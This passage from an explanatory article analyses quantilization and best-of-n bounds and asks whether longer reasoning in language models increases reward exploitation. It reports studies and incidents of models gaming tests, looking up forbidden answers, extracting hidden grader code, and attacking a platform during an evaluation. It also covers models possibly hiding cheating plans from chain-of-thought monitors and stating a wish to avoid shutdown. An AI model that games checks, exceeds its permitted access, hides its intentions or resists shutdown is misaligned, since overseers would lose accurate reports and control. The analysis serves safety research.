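Collecting new labels between rounds can stop the same error from becoming more common each time, although the ceiling still rises tenfold with each round of best-of-10. In the example, 500 pairs of answers from the base policy contain one severe error on average. After one round, 500 pairs from the new model contain about ten, so people are much more likely to notice the flaw. If the retrained reward model then ranks such answers last, the next round almost eliminates them.

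Bakshi and Bose tested one such refresh on the drawer task. They used half of their 500 labels on runs by a planner trained on the other half. With hard search, the true return rose from 504 to 834 for the same total number of labels. This was the most effective remedy they tried.

New labels don't help with errors that the labellers share with the reward model. When one author's comparisons both trained the reward model and set the search strength, the planner gave the scores too much weight and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author's comparisons set the search strength instead, the planner barely searched and opened it in all 10.

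### Quantilizing a sequence of decisions

AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy worked out how to quantilize a whole course of action instead of each step. She uses a *Markov decision process*, in which a system is in one of a finite number of states, takes an action, and moves to a new state with known probabilities. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and may also have a hidden, non-negative penalty. The total harm is the sum of the penalties over time, with later ones counting for less.

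Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, weighted in the same way, and let $Z_\sigma(s)$ be the share for a trusted base policy σ. Kosoy's policy maximizes

$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where η sets how much hidden harm to allow for. The maximum is Taylor's worst-case probability ratio, applied to where the system spends its time.

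Suppose a delivery robot under human control spends 1% of its time in a loading bay. A policy that spends 8% of its time there has a ratio of 8, whether it got there through one choice or 20, so a limit on this ratio doesn't multiply with the number of decisions. But the system has to plan its whole course of action at once, rather than pick from the top few per cent at each step. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that a computer can find the exact solution in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

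Like Taylor's limit for repeated decisions, this guarantee requires harms to be additive. It covers a dangerous combination of steps only if the state records the earlier steps. In a language model, the state would have to be the entire text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be too slow. The method also requires advance knowledge of how actions change the world, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen lacks.

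Nobody appears to have built a language model decoder or a robot planner that enforces a limit of this kind over a whole sequence. A crude version would be easy to make, because the limits at each step multiply. To keep the total below 160 over 20 steps, a system could use best-of-2 at seven steps, which gives a limit of 2^7 = 128, and follow its base policy at the other 13.

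## Whether longer reasoning is uncontrolled optimization

A *reasoning model* does much of its searching before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning to write a long *chain of thought*, in which it can try an approach, find a fault and start again. No outside program draws or ranks the candidates, so if this process is a form of selection, it has no n to put into Taylor's bound. Users routinely request longer reasoning by raising the reasoning-effort setting.

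### Parallel and serial computation

*Test-time compute is* the computation a system uses to answer a query. Best-of-n uses it in parallel on separate attempts at the same problem, while a longer chain of thought uses it serially on a single attempt, in which each step can build on earlier ones.

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which announced a reasoning mode for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covers both serial and parallel reasoning. Users could switch on the serial kind, and accuracy on maths questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. The parallel kind was an experiment in which researchers sampled many independent chains of thought per question and picked an answer without knowing which was right, either by majority vote or with a learned scoring model. Using compute equivalent to 256 samples and a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, the scoring model picked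 the right answer on 84.8% of GPQA science questions, and accuracy with the scoring model kept improving beyond what majority voting could reach.

If the scoring model simply picked the best of 256 answers, no answer became more than 256 times as likely as in a single attempt, and the KL divergence was at most about 4.5 nats. Anthropic didn't explain how it trained the scoring model, and it left the parallel method out of the product it released.

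Developers also sell slower, more expensive modes under names such as "pro" and "deep think". To apply the factor-of-n bound to one of these, a customer would need to know how many attempts it makes, whether they are independent, and how it turns them into one answer. The bound covers only answers that were among the attempts, and if a model reads them all and writes a combined answer, that answer may contain text that appeared in none of them.

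Even a customer who knows n can bound only the optimization that comes from parallel sampling. Each of Claude's 256 attempts was a long chain of thought, so the factor of 256 is relative to a single chain, including any selection within it.

### The case for worry

The worry that longer reasoning is uncontrolled optimization rests on three premises:

1. A model that reasons for longer considers and discards more plans.
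2. Training on an imperfect reward shaped the way it judges those plans.
3. Neither a trusted base policy nor a count of candidates limits how far the choice can go.

If all three premises are true, longer reasoning could lead models to exploit errors in their reward more often, and nobody could compute a limit on the increase. There is a reasonable objection to each premise.

### Trying more and checking more

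Raising the effort setting makes agents try more things. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours per task to improve machine-learning algorithms. In one group of agents, the median number of evaluations rose from 4 at the lowest effort to 16 at the highest. The share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself, rather than things like budgets and logging, also rose from 8% to 64%. An agent that keeps the best of 16 scored versions is doing something like best-of-16, except that it writes each version after seeing the previous one's score.

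The objection is that much of the extra thinking goes into checking work rather than generating more plans. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort settings for eight models on the same maths, science and programming tasks, with the same prompts. They had a language model label the agents' steps and found that evaluation changed more than any other kind of behaviour. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, it averaged 6.6 checks at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5.

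However, a model that revises its work until a check passes is selecting for whatever the check measures. More checking should reduce errors if the model checks its work against what the user asked for, but could make it better at fooling a grader if it checks against its own guess about what the grader will accept.

A model's checks can also be wrong. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the official test rejected it, while the low-effort run passed. In another case, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort but rewrote a project's history, deleting a part the task required it to preserve. Its lower-effort run passed. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per setting, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

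### What reasoning selects for

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever ways of thinking lead to high-scoring answers. When the score comes from unit tests, these can include looking for ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for such habits in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. An automatic check would accept any answer in the right format, so the model could score well by making up an answer. In another, one of the unit tests for a program expected a wrong output.

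They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model exploited the flaws more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All the training mixes included maths and coding, so this pattern fits the idea that models learned the habit from rewarded coding problems. But some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings, so part of the increase reflects ability rather than willingness.

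The objection to this premise is that training also teaches models rules, and a longer chain of thought gives a model more chance to recall and apply them. A quick answer may follow a bad habit that more reasoning would correct. The experiments described below give mixed results on whether longer reasoning mostly corrects exploits or mostly finds them.

### Why the candidates can't be counted

The factor of 4 from best-of-4 sampling doesn't apply to a chain of thought that considers four plans and keeps one, because each new plan depends on what happened to the previous ones.

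Suppose a model considers up to four plans and adopts the first that seems to work. On a hard task, each honest plan works 10% of the time, while a forbidden shortcut always works. Each of the first three plans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the shortcut, but if all three fail, the fourth has a 1 in 5 chance. The model takes the shortcut in about 15% of runs. If all four plans were drawn independently at the original rate of 1 in 1,000, no selection rule could make the model take the shortcut in more than 0.4% of runs.

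On an easy task, where honest plans work 90% of the time, the same model takes the shortcut in 0.13% of runs, because it rarely needs a fourth plan. If it checks every plan against the user's instructions and rejects nine out of ten shortcuts, its shortcut rate on the hard task falls from 15% to 1.5%. Extra reasoning can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what the extra steps do.

Reading the chain of thought doesn't give a reliable count either. Anthropic reported that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their thinking. An operator can still run a reasoning model many times and measure how often it causes a particular kind of harm. But this gives no guarantee about harms that nobody thought to test for, and such a guarantee is the main attraction of Taylor's bound.

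Developers can respond by limiting the model in training, but a penalty on KL divergence doesn't set a firm limit on rare answers, as the spiked policy showed. Developers could also penalize chains of thought that contain plans to cheat, but the model may then learn to leave such plans out of the text and still carry them out. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the chain of thought, which could push a model to conceal its intentions.

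Limits on what a model can do are a better answer to the premise. An agent with no network access can't download a solution, however long it thinks. If the model can't find a way around them, such limits cap the damage without requiring anyone to count plans or trust the model's judgement. They help less when the harm is in the answer itself, such as a hidden flaw in a program that the user then runs.

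### Reinforcement learning and the trusted base policy

Taylor's bound still holds when an operator applies best-of-n to a reasoning model's answers, but the guarantee assumes the model can be trusted, which may no longer be true.

A pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, has no particular tendency to exploit a grader it has never encountered. It may still do so by accident, or because it imitates people who cut corners. But reinforcement learning makes any exploit that was rewarded in training more likely.

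Suppose that training raises a model's exploit rate from 2% to 5.4%, which is the largest relative increase that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found. If the scorer ranks exploits above everything else, best-of-16 returns one whenever the batch contains one:

| Base policy | Exploit rate, single answer | Exploit rate, best-of-16 | Taylor's limit at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 2.0% | 28% | 32% |
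| After reasoning training | 5.4% | 59% | 86% |

This situation is most likely when the operator uses the same tests or reward model for both training and selection. Training has then already made the model more likely to produce answers that exploit the scorer's errors, and selection picks those answers. Selecting with a scorer that has different weaknesses could have the opposite effect. If that scorer ranks exploits last, best-of-16 returns an exploit only when all 16 answers are exploits, which almost never happens at these rates.

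Going back to a pretrained model as the base doesn't easily solve the problem, because that model may rarely succeed at the task. Suppose it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the reasoning model succeeds half the time. Even with a scorer that always recognizes success, the pretrained model needs 693 samples to match the reasoning model's success rate. If the pretrained model exploits the grader once in 10,000 attempts, selecting from that many samples can raise its exploit rate to at most about 7%, compared with 5.4% for a single attempt by the reasoning model. The pretrained model is the safer base only if its exploit rate is low enough to offset the extra selection.

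The effect of serial compute also seems to depend on the initial model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra test-time compute makes models more resistant to attacks, especially models that were already more resistant. If the same holds for exploiting graders, longer reasoning would help most in models that were already less likely to exploit them. This is only a possibility, because resisting an attacker's input is a different problem from not exploiting a grader for an easy reward.

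### Accuracy when reasoning gets longer

The best evidence comes from experiments that change the amount of reasoning but keep the model and the task the same. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which models get worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange and adds irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time without extended reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% when the researchers asked it to think for longer.

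In some tests, the researchers gave the model different reasoning budgets. In others, they let the model decide how long to reason, took five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Sorting by length produced larger declines. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on prompts with five distractions, a drop that did not appear when the researchers set the budget. But a model may write a long chain of thought because it is already confused, so the tests with assigned budgets are better evidence that length itself caused the errors.

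In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor in the real data, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible predictors but were less accurate. This problem largely went away when the model was given examples of real students and their grades.

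The models were probably distracted or overthinking. These declines resemble overoptimization because more computation leads to worse results, but the models had no faulty grader to exploit, and in the counting task they gained nothing by being wrong. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) offers another explanation for results that first improve and then get worse: extra thinking makes a model's answers more variable. Suppose its answers to a numerical question follow a normal distribution around 0, and any answer within 0.25 of 1.5 is correct. The model is right 0.6% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.5, 8.1% with 1.5, and 3.8% with 5. Accuracy rises and then falls, even though the model never gets better or worse at judging answers. The paper recommends using the same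 compute for several independent chains of thought and taking a majority vote.

### Honesty and rule-following

More reasoning often makes models follow rules better. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models with prompts designed to make them disobey their instructions. When the rules were unambiguous, attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. Results were mixed when the rules left room for interpretation, because attackers could word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules.

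More thought can help a model apply a clear rule more reliably, but it doesn't repair a rule with a loophole. This difference matters for the worry about reward exploitation because an imperfect reward is closer to a rule with a loophole. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) adds that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. If an attacker can see the intermediate steps, a longer chain exposes more text that might contain what the attacker wants.

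*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) asked models to choose between honesty and deception when honesty had a cost. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The researchers either made the model answer at once or told it to reason first for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once. Reasoning first made them more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

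The arguments in the models' reasoning don't seem to explain their honesty. Given the reasoning without its conclusion, another model correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but did no better than chance on the deceptive ones. Deceptive choices were also less stable. Rewording the question or resampling the answer changed many of them to honest ones but rarely changed the honest choices.

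Yuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning moves a model towards its more stable answers. If so, longer reasoning here acts less like a maximizer than like a majority vote, which favours the model's usual answer over rare ones. This is reassuring only where the usual answer is good, and for a model that has learned to exploit graders, the usual answer might be an exploit. The study's dilemmas also asked for recommendations, and no grader rewarded deception.

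Longer reasoning doesn't always lead to safer statements. Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about being shut down. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed no wish to survive fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. These are stated preferences in multiple-choice questions, and Claude often questioned whether its preference was real, so they are weak evidence about how a model would act.

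### Exploitation when effort varies

Two studies measured exploitation directly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort in their eight settings. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. All six models exploited flaws more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models.

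Results varied widely around the average from one setting to another. For every model, more reasoning reduced exploitation in at least one setting. In a sales task where a model could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales, more reasoning effort made the Claude models less likely to cheat, but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to. The two Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest exploit rates with no reasoning. If reasoning were simply a stronger search for reward, exploitation should have been lowest without it.

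Telling the models not to use the particular exploit also reduced its frequency in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales task, this instruction brought cheating close to zero. However, the researchers could give it only because they knew which exploit to forbid, and an operator usually won't know that.

Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents try to fix problems in real software projects. The original test environment could contain the project's full history, including the accepted fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "extra high" effort.

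Best-of-4 at low effort could not have raised the rate above 64%, even with a scorer that always preferred answers from runs that looked up the fix. Changing the effort setting therefore raised the rate more than best-of-4 could have. An operator should treat each effort setting as a separate base policy, since the rate at high effort may be far higher than the rate measured at low effort.

Longer runs offer more opportunities to look something up, but this explains only part of the increase. On tasks the model solved at every setting, its average run grew from 14.7 calls to 28.4. If each call had the same small chance of leading to a look-up, the rate would have risen from 15.9% to only about 28%. This rough calculation suggests that higher effort changed the model's strategy as well as the length of its runs.

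The researchers then removed the project history and cut off most network access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high effort. The restrictions blocked these attempts, and the share of tasks it solved at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Limiting the model's actions therefore stopped the shortcut without making the model less inclined to take it. Some of the fall might come from blocking legitimate uses of the network.

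This is the clearest evidence that higher effort can lead a model to seek a high score in an unintended way, but it comes from one model on one benchmark, with one run per task. Sun and colleagues call looking up the fix a shortcut, though a programmer allowed to consult a project's history might reasonably look it up too. Doing so undermines the benchmark as a test of problem-solving, but the model may not have knowingly broken a rule.

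### Cases where nobody varied the effort

Other well-known cases show reasoning models exploiting their tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of test-time compute. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Bondarenko and colleagues in which reasoning models exploited a simple chess task. The demonstration covers only one toy setting, and it doesn't show whether the cause is the time the models spend thinking, the reinforcement learning that taught them to think, or greater general ability.

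The same problem applies to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR says a model cheats when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

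| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. In best-of-n terms, the test's score is the proxy reward and legitimate success is the true reward, and cheating has made the two diverge widely. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

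The evaluation does not establish what caused the cheating. METR did not report results at different effort settings, and it believes that the prompts and the exact task wording can also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents were therefore reasoning about a scorer whose workings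 they had partly guessed, whereas best-of-n selects with a scorer that the operator chose and can test.

Many of the agents had also received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because of an accidental flaw in the test. This alone could have made them look for another way to score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of three puzzle games in which five models could cheat, and for most models and games, cheating became more common as the game got harder. Harder tasks also tend to produce longer reasoning, so long chains of thought could correlate strongly with cheating even if longer reasoning caused none of it.
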